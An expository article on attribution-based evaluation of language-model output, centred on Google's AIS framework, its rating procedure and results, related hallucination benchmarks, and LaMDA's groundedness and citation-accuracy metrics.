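# Judging Generated Text by Its Cited Sources: Attribution as a Standard of Evaluation

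## Why evaluators began to ask for sources

Attribution, in the evaluation of machine-generated text, is the relation between a claim and an identified source that supports it. From late 2021, research groups at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind began to score language models on it. A judge who works this way reads a generated statement next to a document and decides whether a careful reader could infer the whole statement from that document. Whether the statement is true is a separate matter, and the judge leaves it alone. (Machine-learning researchers also use "attribution" for tracing an output back to training examples, which is a different subject.)

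Evaluators began to ask for sources because language models can repeat popular errors. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it builds its answers from those predictions. The training rewards likely continuations, which can include common mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this weakness with 817 questions, on subjects from health to law, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, answered that a smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family.

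Those scores are now old, but models still make fluent errors. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), published in December 2026, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. The top model scored 92.4%. Fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same set of questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots also gave outdated figures and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

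One remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or the open web, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input along with the question. Researchers call the result grounded generation, since the text is meant to rest on those documents and not only on what the model learned in training. Retrieval helps, but a model can still write things that its documents don't contain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 950 opening questions and a series of follow-ups, with instructions to cite sources for factual claims. On the legal, medical and research questions, a claim counted as a hallucination if its reference did not exist or did not support it. For programming questions, the paper checked for invented packages and functions. The strongest set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination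 rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search.

### From truth to support

Developers need judges to measure a model and to train it on their verdicts. Almost anyone can mark the mirror answer as false, but a claim about how protein kinase inhibitors act on a tumour is harder to judge. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) notes that checking an answer that has no references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Some claims can't be settled by experts either. Economists who have studied the minimum wage for years disagree about its effect on employment, so nobody can give a rater the correct label.

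Asking whether a source supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true, removes most of the burden of judging factuality. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) avoids absolute judgements of factuality and tests only whether one can affirm a statement "according to" its source. A rater with no medical training can often do this for a medical claim, given the right paragraph of the source. However, a statement can pass the test even if its source is unreliable. Rashkin and colleagues accepted this limitation and left source quality to other measures.

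Wikipedia has long had a similar rule. Its verifiability policy bars material that no reliable source has published, even if an editor is sure it is true. An older version of the policy gave the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth".

Checking whether a source supports a claim is easier than checking whether the claim is true, but it still takes time. To test their automatic judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check ten answers to research questions, which contained just over 120 claims. The work took around ten hours because the students first had to understand the cited papers. The two agreed on 92.5% of the verdicts about whether a paper's content supported the claim.

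### Precursors in summarization, search and AI policy

Researchers working on automatic summaries had already distinguished between whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The source of a summary is always known, since it is the article being summarized. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC news articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three annotators marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. The researchers called these stretches hallucinations, whether or not they were true. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. The journalist's summary correctly gave the year as "2016", but this still counted as a hallucination.

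Annotators judged truth in a separate round, in which they could use Wikipedia and Google Search. The best system, a summarizer built on Google's pretrained model BERT, produced fully supported summaries for 26.9% of the articles. Including summaries that went beyond the article but were factually correct raised the figure only to 34.7%, so nearly all of this system's unsupported summaries were wrong. The journalists' summaries were fully supported for only 23.1% of the articles. Maynez and colleagues assumed without checking that these summaries were factual. If they were, the journalists did far better than the best system on truth, and scored lower on support because they had added what they knew. Maynez and colleagues favoured tolerating such additions, which a strict attribution test counts as failures, and noted that the field had no consensus on the point.

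The next precursor came from search. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) called language models "dilettantes" because they learn assertions from their training text without learning which document each one came from, and so can't justify what they produce. Their example was a query about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns a list of pages for the user to read, whereas a language model of 2021 returned a coherent paragraph with no sign of where it came from or how far to trust it. The system they proposed would return the paragraph with references, much as a good Wikipedia entry links each assertion of fact to a source.

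Metzler and colleagues saw two ways to build a system that cites its sources. A single model could learn to generate text and citations together, which they expected to be harder but to work better. Or a developer could take an ordinary language model and add a step that looks for a fitting document after the text is written. They warned that the second design separates writing from citing, so the citations may not match the text.

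Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, came at the matter from policy, and they kept truth as the target. They distinguished a truthful system, which states only what is true, from an honest one, which states only what it believes:

$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \qquad \text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

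"Truthful AI" favours truthfulness over honesty as a standard because an outsider can check whether a statement is true without settling what, if anything, a model believes. Since no system is always right, the paper proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

On the question of who decides, Evans and colleagues discussed expert panels, prediction markets and bodies modelled on courts. They worried that political interests could capture any of these and use it for censorship. They also noted that evaluators who can't verify a system's claim must either penalise it or take it on trust.

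Evans and colleagues wrote that training a model to retrieve its facts from trusted texts "shifts much of the problem of truthfulness to the construction of reliable sources". This might be a helpful way to split the problem into whether the source is right and whether the claim follows from it. It fits well with later work on attribution, which measures the second part. Judging whether a source is right may well get harder, since Evans and colleagues expected AI systems to eventually write most of the text on the web.

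### Automatic judges and question sets

Human judgement of support is slow, so researchers began using other models for some of it. An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Maynez and colleagues ran one on their summaries, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of support and 0.26 with human judgements of truth. These correlations are modest, but the usual measures of word overlap did much worse. They also pointed out that it is easy to cheat the entailment measure by copying the first sentence of the article, which always follows from the article.

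A reward model learns from raters' comparisons of pairs of answers to predict how much raters would like a new answer, which it expresses as a score. Developers can train a language model to raise that score, or they can use best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, the system generates n answers to the same question, say 16 or 64, and keeps the one with the highest score. This method requires more computing for each answer but no further training of the language model.

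Most of the questions came from a few public collections. ELI5 takes its questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a good answer is about a paragraph long. Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. TruthfulQA, the set of questions about tempting misconceptions, scores whether answers are true. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues therefore also rated whether each answer was informative.

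### Three questions about one claim

When a generated claim has a citation, an evaluator can ask whether the claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the model used that source to produce it.

Whether a claim is true, whether its cited source supports it, and whether the model used that source are separate questions. Suppose a user asks when the bridge in a certain town opened, and a model answers "1932" and cites a tourist brochure. The brochure gives 1932, so it supports the claim, but the date is a misprint. The bridge opened in 1934, so the claim is false. If the model had answered "1934" and cited the same brochure, the claim would have been true but unsupported. Now suppose the model produced "1932" from its training, before any search, and a separate step then found the brochure because its date matched. The brochure would still support the claim, but the model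 would not have used it to produce the answer.

Each question also calls for different evidence. The first requires facts about the bridge, and the second requires only the claim and the brochure. The third depends on what happened inside the system, so comparing the claim with the brochure cannot answer it. Researchers call this third property citation faithfulness. They use the term post-rationalization when a system writes the answer first and attaches a plausible source afterwards. They need experiments on the model to tell the two apart.

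In practice, people often treat the questions as one. Fan and colleagues take a quotation that they can find in the cited document as evidence that the model drew on that document. That inference is often right, but the brochure shows how it can fail. They are more careful about the second question, and check separately whether the reference exists and whether its content supports the claim. One model in their study described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, so the claim would pass if a reader checked only the link, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

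The invented figures below illustrate how far a score for support can differ from a score for truth. Two systems each make 100 claims, and a judge who knows all the facts sorts them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 70 | 60 |
| Supported and false | 8 | 18 |
| Unsupported and true | 15 | 5 |
| Unsupported and false | 7 | 17 |
| **Attribution score** | **78%** | **78%** |
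| **Claims that are true** | **85%** | **65%** |

An evaluator who measures only attribution would call the systems equal, although B makes more than twice as many false claims as A (35 against 15). To see where the difference comes from, write $a$ for the share of claims with support, $p$ for the share of supported claims that are true, and $q$ for the share of unsupported claims that are true. The overall share of true claims is then

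$$T = a\,p + (1-a)\,q.$$

Attribution measures $a$, which is 0.78 for both systems, but not $p$ or $q$. The share of supported claims that are true, $p$, is 70/78 for A, or about 90%, and 60/78 for B, or about 77%. A false claim that follows from its source points to an error in the source, so B's lower figure means that B cites worse documents. The systems differ more on $q$, the share of unsupported claims that are true, which is about 68% for A (15 of 22) and 23% for B (5 of 22). The attribution score counts all 44 unsupported claims as failures.

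## The AIS framework: "According to the source, this is so"

An attribution score depends on what its users count as support. Rashkin and colleagues at Google wrote the definition that much later work starts from and called it Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). They posted it in December 2021, and *Computational Linguistics* published a revised version in 2023 with the same main results and some extra experiments on how to put the question to raters. AIS is still in use. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites it as the framework for judging whether identified sources support a statement.

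The core of AIS is a test that needs no training to understand. A reader puts "According to P" in front of a statement s, where P is a source, and judges whether the result is right. Most of the formal definition deals with cases where s is unclear on its own or people disagree about the answer.

### Sentences that stand alone

The simplest case is what Rashkin and colleagues call a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time at which to read it. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies. Harrison, the Beatles' guitarist, died in November 2001, so the sentence was false in 2010 and true in 2021, but in both years a reader who knew the date could tell what it asserted. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because it gives no point in time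 and Harrison was 25 for only one year of his life. Specifying the time makes it a standalone proposition, as in "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

Let K be a corpus, such as Wikipedia or a set of web pages, and let P be one or more parts of it, such as a paragraph. A standalone proposition s, read at time t, is AIS if and only if

1. the system provides P along with s, and
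2. the pair (s, t) is attributable to P.

The second condition holds if and only if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence, interpreting s as of time t.

Rashkin and colleagues work through the Harrison sentence with all of Wikipedia as K and noon on 21 December 2021 as t. P is a single paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his debut solo album as November 1968. It does not give his age, so a reader has to subtract 1943 from 1968 and notice that his birthday fell before November. The definition allows this inference, as well as inferences that draw on several parts of the corpus.

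The first condition requires the system to supply the source. A sentence without one fails, even if many documents would have supported it.

The second condition relies on a hearer's judgement rather than on whether s follows logically from P, and the two can differ. "Either it is raining in Leeds or it is not" follows from any document, but few people would say it is so according to a tourist brochure. Hearers also fill gaps with what they already know, so they may affirm statements that P alone does not imply.

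### Sentences in a conversation

Most sentences in a conversation depend on context for their meaning. In the main example of Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Anyone following the conversation understands the reply, but we can't yet apply the "According to" test to it.

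The solution is to test a paraphrase. Linguists use the word explicature for a paraphrase that keeps what a sentence means in its context but makes sense without that context. Write the context as $c = (c_l, t)$, where $c_l$ is everything said earlier in the conversation and t is the time. Let $\bar{c} = (\varepsilon, t)$ be the same time with no earlier conversation. The explicatures of a sentence x are then

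$$E(c, x) = \{\, e : e \text{ is interpretable in } \bar{c}, \text{ and } e \text{ in } \bar{c} \text{ has the truth conditions of } x \text{ in } c \,\}$$

where each e is a declarative sentence or a question. E is a set because there are usually several ways to word the same paraphrase, and any of them will do. If the meaning of x in its context is unclear, then $E(c, x) = \text{NULL}$ and x is uninterpretable.

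The explicature of "he was 25 years old" is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, which specifies both the person and the occasion. The fragment "25 years old" has the same explicature, which is useful because systems often answer in fragments. The reply "the band was The Beatles" would get NULL because nobody had mentioned a band. "It was 25" also gets NULL, because "it" is a strange way to refer to a person's age.

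In one variant of the dialogue, the system's first reply wrongly dates the album to July 2006. The explicature of the second reply stays the same, so the wrong date counts against only the first reply.

The full definition applies to any sentence s in a context c. The sentence is AIS if and only if

1. the system provides a set of parts P of a corpus K along with s,
2. s has a clear meaning in c, so $E(c, s)$ is not NULL,
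3. its explicature meets the definition of a standalone proposition, and
4. the pair $(E(c, s), t)$ is attributable to P, by the "According to" test.

The third condition excludes questions. "Have you heard that album?" has a clear explicature, but "According to Wikipedia, have you heard the album 'Wonderwall Music'?" makes no sense.

### How much a reader may add

A second example from Rashkin and colleagues is harder. A source gives the running times of three films in their theatrical editions as 178 minutes for "The Fellowship of the Ring", 179 for "The Two Towers" and 201 for "The Return of the King". The claim is that the full running time of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy is 558 minutes. The three times add up to 558, but the reader also has to know that these films make up the trilogy, which the source does not state, and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical editions and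 not a longer cut.

Whether the claim passes depends on how much of this the generic hearer knows. The generic hearer is an idealization, and in practice a pool of raters produces the score. In an earlier version of the paper, posted in 2022, Rashkin and colleagues told raters to apply the test strictly and to assume nothing beyond the text. The journal version instead lists strictness and background knowledge among the things on which raters may differ.

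In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object to this part of the definition because real raters differ in culture and expertise, and rating guidelines often fail to specify how much outside knowledge a rater may use. In one of their examples, a golf article reports that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and a model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A rater who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket would consider the claim supported, while a rater who doesn't would consider it unsupported. Another summary dates a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the article mentions only that it was the prize's 46th year.

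Ding and colleagues put such cases into a class of their own. Let D be the document and W the reader's knowledge of the world, leaving out knowledge of the language itself. A sentence s is "Out-Dependent" if

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad D \cup W \vDash s,$$

which means that the document alone does not imply s, but the document and world knowledge together do. The trilogy's running time belongs in this class. Harrison's age does not, since reading "his debut solo album" as Harrison's album takes only a knowledge of English.

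Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, some by GPT-5, and labeled about 9% Out-Dependent. Two raters who differed only in how much outside knowledge they allowed could therefore score those summaries about nine points apart.

Rashkin and colleagues accept that raters will draw on what they know and that this makes the ratings noisy. They also write that AIS sets no policy on how far an output may go beyond its source, and that users have to set this limit themselves. This is reasonable for a general framework, but scores from two research groups are comparable only if both set the same limit.

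### Rating in two stages

To test whether people could apply the definition, Rashkin and colleagues worked with nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, who had no background in linguistics. Their training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, for which they had to justify every rating in writing. Five of the nine rated each item, and the researchers used the majority rating.

In the first stage, raters saw the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source. They answered the question "Is all of the information relayed by the system response interpretable to you?" Hiding the source matters because people try to make sense of what they read, and a rater who could see the source could work out what an unclear pronoun refers to and forgive it. In one training example, a summary reports that seismologists put "the magnitude" at 7.9. Raters should reject it because it does not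 identify the earthquake. The same summary passes if it specifies that the earthquake was the one that hit Kathmandu.

Raters who answered yes went on to the second stage, in which they saw the source and judged whether it fully supported everything in the output. The instructions suggested applying the "According to" test. They also suggested a test from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, in which raters imagine that they wrote the source and ask whether they would accept the output as an accurate representation of it.

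An answer fails if it adds even a small detail that the source does not support. If the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, "1904" passes but "late 1904" fails, even though the subway did open in October. In another training example, the answer credits six basketball players with four All-Star MVP awards each. The whole answer fails because the source lists four awards for only two of them and three for the rest.

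This all-or-nothing rule applied to entire outputs, including summaries of several sentences, because two supported statements can mislead in combination, for instance if a summary puts events in the wrong order. But under this rule, a system that is equally reliable on every claim fails more often on longer outputs. If each claim independently has probability p of being supported, an output with n claims passes with probability $p^n$. At p = 0.95, a one-claim answer passes 95% of the time, a three-claim answer 86% and a ten-claim answer 60%.

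Some later researchers have dropped the all-or-nothing rule. *LAQuer* (2025) has raters judge each fact in an output separately and averages the verdicts. An output with nine supported facts out of ten scores 90%, instead of the zero it would get under the original rule. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) argues that support from a whole document is of little use to a reader who has to find the relevant passage, so its metric checks each sentence of the source.

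Raters could also flag an item, which removed it from that rater's queue. Most of the permitted reasons were technical faults, such as missing text or garbled characters, but raters could also flag an item because its source took expert knowledge to understand. The instructions give the example of a table of the chemical reactions in the Krebs cycle. The study therefore set aside some of the hardest tests of whether laypeople can check specialist claims.

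### Results on four datasets

The study covered three tasks in which the output should always rest on a given source. The first was conversational question answering, with two datasets, QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one participant in a chat can draw on sentences from Wikipedia. The second task was writing short summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM), and the third was writing a sentence to describe highlighted cells in a table (ToTTo). Rashkin and colleagues sampled 200 outputs from each system and 200 human-written reference texts from each dataset. They supplied the right passage in advance for the two conversational datasets, so the results don't measure whether a system can find a good source by itself.

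The table gives a selection. "AIS" is the share of interpretable outputs that the source supported. The last column is the product of the two shares, which is the percentage of all unflagged outputs that passed both stages.

| Dataset | Text | Interpretable (%) | AIS (%) | Passed both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | T5 small, pretrained only | 43.0 | 82.6 | 35.5 |
| QReCC | T5 small, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
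| QReCC | T5 small, fine-tuned, no document | 57.8 | 25.2 | 14.6 |
| QReCC | Reference | 99.0 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 base | 98.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 with controls | 99.5 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Reference | 100.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| CNN/DM | MatchSum (extractive) | 90.0 | 99.4 | 89.5 |
| CNN/DM | BigBird (abstractive) | 90.0 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
| CNN/DM | Reference | 86.0 | 54.1 | 46.5 |
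| ToTTo | ByT5 base | 78.9 | 88.5 | 69.8 |
| ToTTo | T5 base | 91.1 | 86.6 | 78.9 |
| ToTTo | Reference | 83.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |

The QReCC rows include a check on the measure itself, since a score for support ought to fall when a model loses its source. A small version of T5, a Google language model from 2020, was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples from the dataset. It scored 87.9% when given the source document, while a version given only the conversation scored 25.2%. Some of the failures were plain repetition. When asked which other album The Verve had released, the model without the document copied a sentence from earlier in the conversation, and all five raters failed the answer.

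The remaining 25.2% of interpretable answers had support in a document that the model had never seen, so support alone can't show that a model used its source.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, how a model was trained made the most difference. An ordinary T5 scored 39.8%, while a version trained with control tags, which steered it towards text that stays close to the evidence, scored 92.4%.

#### The denominator

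Since AIS is a share of interpretable outputs, a system can score well even if it produces few of them. The pretrained T5 in the first row was not trained on the dataset, and much of what it wrote made no sense. Raters could interpret 86 of its 200 outputs and found that the source supported 71 of those. That gives an AIS score of 82.6%, only about five points below the fine-tuned model. As a share of all 200 outputs, its supported outputs come to 35.5%, compared with 87.0% for the fine-tuned model.

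The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. On ToTTo, ByT5 base has a slightly higher AIS score than T5 base (88.5% against 86.6%, not a statistically significant difference). But raters couldn't interpret as many of its sentences, and its combined figure is nine points lower. Readers need both shares, which Rashkin and colleagues report in every case.

#### Copying from the source

Extractive summarizers copy sentences from the article, while abstractive ones write new sentences. On CNN/DM, the extractive MatchSum scored 99.4%, a hybrid system that can copy words from the article scored 97.8%, and the abstractive BigBird scored 87.2%. This order is expected, since a summary that quotes the article is less likely to misreport it.

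A summary made only of text copied from its source can still misrepresent that source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 extractive summaries of CNN/DM articles by 16 systems, including MatchSum, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. In one case, a system joined two fragments of an article about an Indian army team's plan to clear rubbish from Mount Everest. The resulting summary implied that more than 200 climbers had died cleaning up the rubbish, but they had died trying to climb the mountain.

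Much of the gap between 30.3% and MatchSum's 0.6% failure rate comes from what each study counts. The most common problems Zhang and colleagues found were pronouns with nothing to refer to and linking words such as "but" with nothing before them. In the AIS procedure these belong to the first stage, which MatchSum failed 10% of the time. Pronouns pointed to the wrong thing in 3.9% of the summaries and linking words did in 1.1%, while a further 4.9% misled readers in some other way. These last three kinds of error should fail the second AIS stage, where misleading wording counts as a failure. The comparison is rough, because two of the 16 systems were especially prone to such errors. Still, Zhang and colleagues' annotators were researchers in the field who spent about three months on the job, and the raters in Hyderabad probably missed some of these errors.

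#### Human-written references

Only 15.6% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia passed, the lowest AIS score in the table. In CNN/DM, 54.1% of the interpretable reference summaries passed.

The chat partners in Wizard of Wikipedia had instructions to be engaging as well as informative, and they talked about themselves. One replied to a remark about Kentucky with "my parents are from kentucky!", which the encyclopedia does not support. The CNN/DM summaries are highlights that journalists wrote to accompany their articles. One includes the detail that the football club Blackpool are bottom of their division, which is not in the article. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the journalist may have expected sports readers to know it already. Maynez and colleagues had found that BBC journalists also put information in summaries that was not in the articles.

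A model trained on such references learns to add things its source does not contain. Rashkin and colleagues conclude that the field needs better training data. Another conclusion is that people who write well for an audience do not confine themselves to one document, so a low AIS score does not always mean the writing is bad.

### Agreement between raters

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

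$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if raters answered at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, alpha for the support question was .69 for CNN/DM, .74 for ToTTo, .76 for QReCC and .79 for Wizard of Wikipedia. Pairs of raters gave the same answer around 90% of the time.

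Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 items each from QReCC and CNN/DM, first separately and then together until they reached a consensus. Agreement between the annotators and this expert consensus was lower, at .54 on QReCC and .61 on CNN/DM. Most disagreements involved vague wording in the output or the source, which the experts tended to judge more strictly than the annotators did. For example, the annotators, but not the experts, accepted an answer describing a charity fund that John Mayer had created. The source sentence about the fund credits it to "mayer" alone, although the next sentence mentions "john mayer items" that the foundation auctions.

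The annotators were not always lenient about names. Another answer reported that Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, received an award from a college of the University of California, Davis, in 2009. The source describes the same award and year but calls the recipient only "she" and "veneman". Three of the five raters failed the answer. The instructions also say that if a passage about a golf tournament never names the tournament, raters should flag the item and leave it out. An unclear reference in a source can therefore lead to a pass, a fail or an exclusion.

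Agreement on interpretability was lower. For CNN/DM summaries, alpha was .46 among the annotators and −.04 between the annotators and the experts, which is no better than chance. This matters for the 99.4% for extractive summaries, because the experts would have passed a different set of summaries to the second stage. Rashkin and colleagues defend the lenient first stage as a filter and point out that agreement on support was much better.

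The journal version also tests the procedure with new groups of raters who lacked the first group's training. They judged 200 CNN/DM summaries under the original design and three variants. One variant dropped the interpretability question, another replaced yes or no with a five-point scale, and the third had raters judge each sentence separately. On the 50 summaries that experts had also rated, the majority verdict matched the experts' in 27 cases under the original design and 26 to 31 under the variants. The differences between designs were not significant, but agreement was low under all four, which suggests that training matters a good deal. All four designs still ranked the systems in the same order. AIS ratings therefore seem safer for comparing systems judged by the same group of raters than for estimating how often a system's output is supported.

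Human rating is also slow. At the end of the main study, a rater still needed about 73 seconds for a conversational answer and more than four minutes for a summary, mostly to read the source. Later researchers have automated it, although *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic judges can overestimate or underestimate the error rate that humans report.

### What the test leaves out

A reply can pass without answering the question. In one QReCC conversation, a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place. The model replied that groups such as the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and the Kinks were at the forefront of it. The source has almost the same sentence, so raters passed the reply. The reply gives no era, although the source gives it as the mid-1960s.

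The raters were following instructions to ignore relevance. Rashkin and colleagues report that this was difficult to teach, because people naturally judge a reply as a whole. The instructions also told raters to disregard whether the source was correct or trustworthy. A developer who optimized for AIS alone could get a near-perfect score with a system that answered every question by copying a clear sentence from its source.

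Separating these qualities is useful because a single mark for overall quality would not show which part of a system had failed. But it also gives the user of an AIS score more to measure, since fluency, relevance and repetition each need their own rating, and judging factuality also requires rating the source.

The framework does not cover commands, requests, or most questions, because they assert nothing. Some questions do contain a hidden assertion. "When did Harrison leave the Beatles?" assumes that he left, and Rashkin and colleagues leave open whether raters should check such assumptions. They also exclude small talk, where strict attribution would work against the purpose of the conversation. They know of no clear way to score only the informative part when a system mixes small talk with information, and they ask whether anyone should build systems in which users can't tell which statements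 rest on a source.

### Is attribution necessary?

Rashkin and colleagues call verification against a known source "a necessary but not sufficient step in ensuring the quality of generated text". The British Invasion reply shows that it is not sufficient. It is less clear that verification is necessary, because some of their own examples are true and useful statements that fail it.

In one QReCC example, a user asks which musical the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from, and the reference answer is the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical "Carousel". The source is a passage about Liverpool football club, whose supporters sing the song at matches. It names the musical and its writers but not the year, so the answer fails AIS even though the year is correct. Blackpool's league position is a similar case.

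A defender of AIS can reply that these claims lacked support only in the passage that came with them. Any history of Broadway gives the date of "Carousel", and an answer that cited one would have passed. On this view, a claim only needs a suitable source to exist somewhere, which is close to the looser criterion that Google used for its chatbot LaMDA. Nearly all common knowledge would then qualify, since somebody has published the fact that Paris is in France. But the first condition in the formal definition of AIS fails any sentence that comes without a source, even "Paris is in France", which hardly any reader would want to look up.

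Original reasoning is a harder case for the defender, because there may be no source to find. Short inferences are not a problem. If one document gives a town's population and another its library budget, a system can work out the spending per head, and a reader can affirm that the figure is right according to the two documents, even if nobody has published it. But suppose a system proves a new theorem from the axioms in a textbook. The theorem follows from the textbook as surely as Harrison's age follows from his date of birth, yet it would be odd to say "According to the textbook" and then state a result that the textbook's author had never seen. Asking whether the author would accept the theorem as an accurate representation of the book does not help either.

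The proof itself does not count as the source, even though it is what convinces a reader, because the system wrote it and Rashkin and colleagues specify that the source must be "independent".

The claim that attribution is necessary holds for the tasks that Rashkin and colleagues studied. They chose these tasks because a summary should be based on its article and a table description on its table. The claim is too strong for generated text in general. Readers need some way to check what a system tells them, but for a theorem, a proof they can follow works better than a citation.

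## LaMDA: groundedness, informativeness and citation accuracy

In January 2022, a month after the AIS paper appeared, Google published a measure of support that does not require a system to name its source. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of language models for open-ended conversation, the largest with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It scores the models' replies with three percentages, called groundedness, informativeness and citation accuracy. Matthew Lamm and Lora Aroyo co-wrote both papers, and *LaMDA* describes AIS as the more precise approach.

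### Three fractions

Many replies in a conversation state nothing about the world, so it matters which replies go into the denominator. Let N be the number of all responses, C the number that make claims about the external world, and S the number of those whose claims authoritative external sources can support. Then

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{S}{C} \qquad \text{informativeness} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

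For citation accuracy, let C′ be the number of responses with explicit claims about the world, leaving out well-known facts such as "horses have four legs", and let U be the number of these that give the URLs of their sources:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{U}{C'}.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 responses. Of these, 60 make claims about the world, and an authoritative source supports 45 of those. Groundedness is 45/60, or 75%, and informativeness is 45/100, or 45%. If 10 of the 60 state only well-known facts, and 30 of the other 50 cite a URL, citation accuracy is 30/50, or 60%.

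A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no claim, so it lowers informativeness and leaves groundedness unchanged. Without the informativeness metric, a model that rarely makes claims could still get a high score. If the model in the example made only 20 claims and 19 of them had support, its groundedness would rise from 75% to 95%, but its informativeness would fall from 45% to 19%.

A model can also score well on groundedness without citing anything. When a user asked who Shaun White was, a version of the model with no search tool replied, "A pro snowboarder". LaMDA replied that he was an American snowboarder and linked to his Wikipedia page. Both replies count as grounded because many sources would support either one. The first reply fails under AIS, which requires the system to supply the source.

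Citation accuracy does reward a response for including a link, but the name is misleading because the metric does not test whether the linked page supports the claim. In another conversation, a user had 184,624 apples, gave away 18,371 and asked how many were left. The correct answer is 166,253, but LaMDA replied that there were six and linked to a question-and-answer site. The rating instructions treat any response with a URL as containing a factual claim, so a reply like this one would count towards citation accuracy.

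*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a later study of legal research tools, calls an answer "ungrounded" if its key claims have no citation, and "misgrounded" if they have one but the answer misreads the source or the source does not apply. Citation accuracy can detect only ungrounded answers.

### How the raters judged

The test used 784 dialogue turns from *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018), one of the datasets Rashkin and colleagues used. The model wrote the next reply, three crowdworkers rated it, and the majority determined the final rating. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) add, in a Google blog post also titled *LaMDA*, that the groundedness test set was meant to be especially difficult.

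Raters first decided whether they could understand the conversation, and then whether the reply contained any factual claim. Statements about the speaker, the user or people unknown to the public did not count as factual claims, because LaMDA can improvise a persona. For example, "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source, but a claim about when Julius Caesar was born does. LaMDA's raters would therefore have left "my parents are from kentucky!", the human reply that failed under AIS, out of the denominator for groundedness.

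If a reply contained a claim, raters answered the question "Is B's response factually correct?", where B is the speaker who gave the reply. They had to check every claim with a search tool and answer no if a link did not open or if anything in the reply contradicted the general consensus in the search results. For disputed matters, they could answer "Not Sure".

This procedure differs from the paper's own definition of groundedness, which concerns whether sources can support a response. The raters instead judged whether the response was correct, using agreement among search results as their standard. For undisputed facts, the two tests give much the same result. They differ on popular misconceptions, because a rater may find the same error on many pages and pass a false reply. A careful rater who found one authoritative page contradicted by many unreliable ones would have had to decide what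 "consensus" meant.

Thoppilan and colleagues did not study how the raters disagreed with one another, and they made only limited efforts to compare the ratings with those of experts. Nobody knows whether LaMDA's raters were more lenient than experts, as the AIS annotators were.

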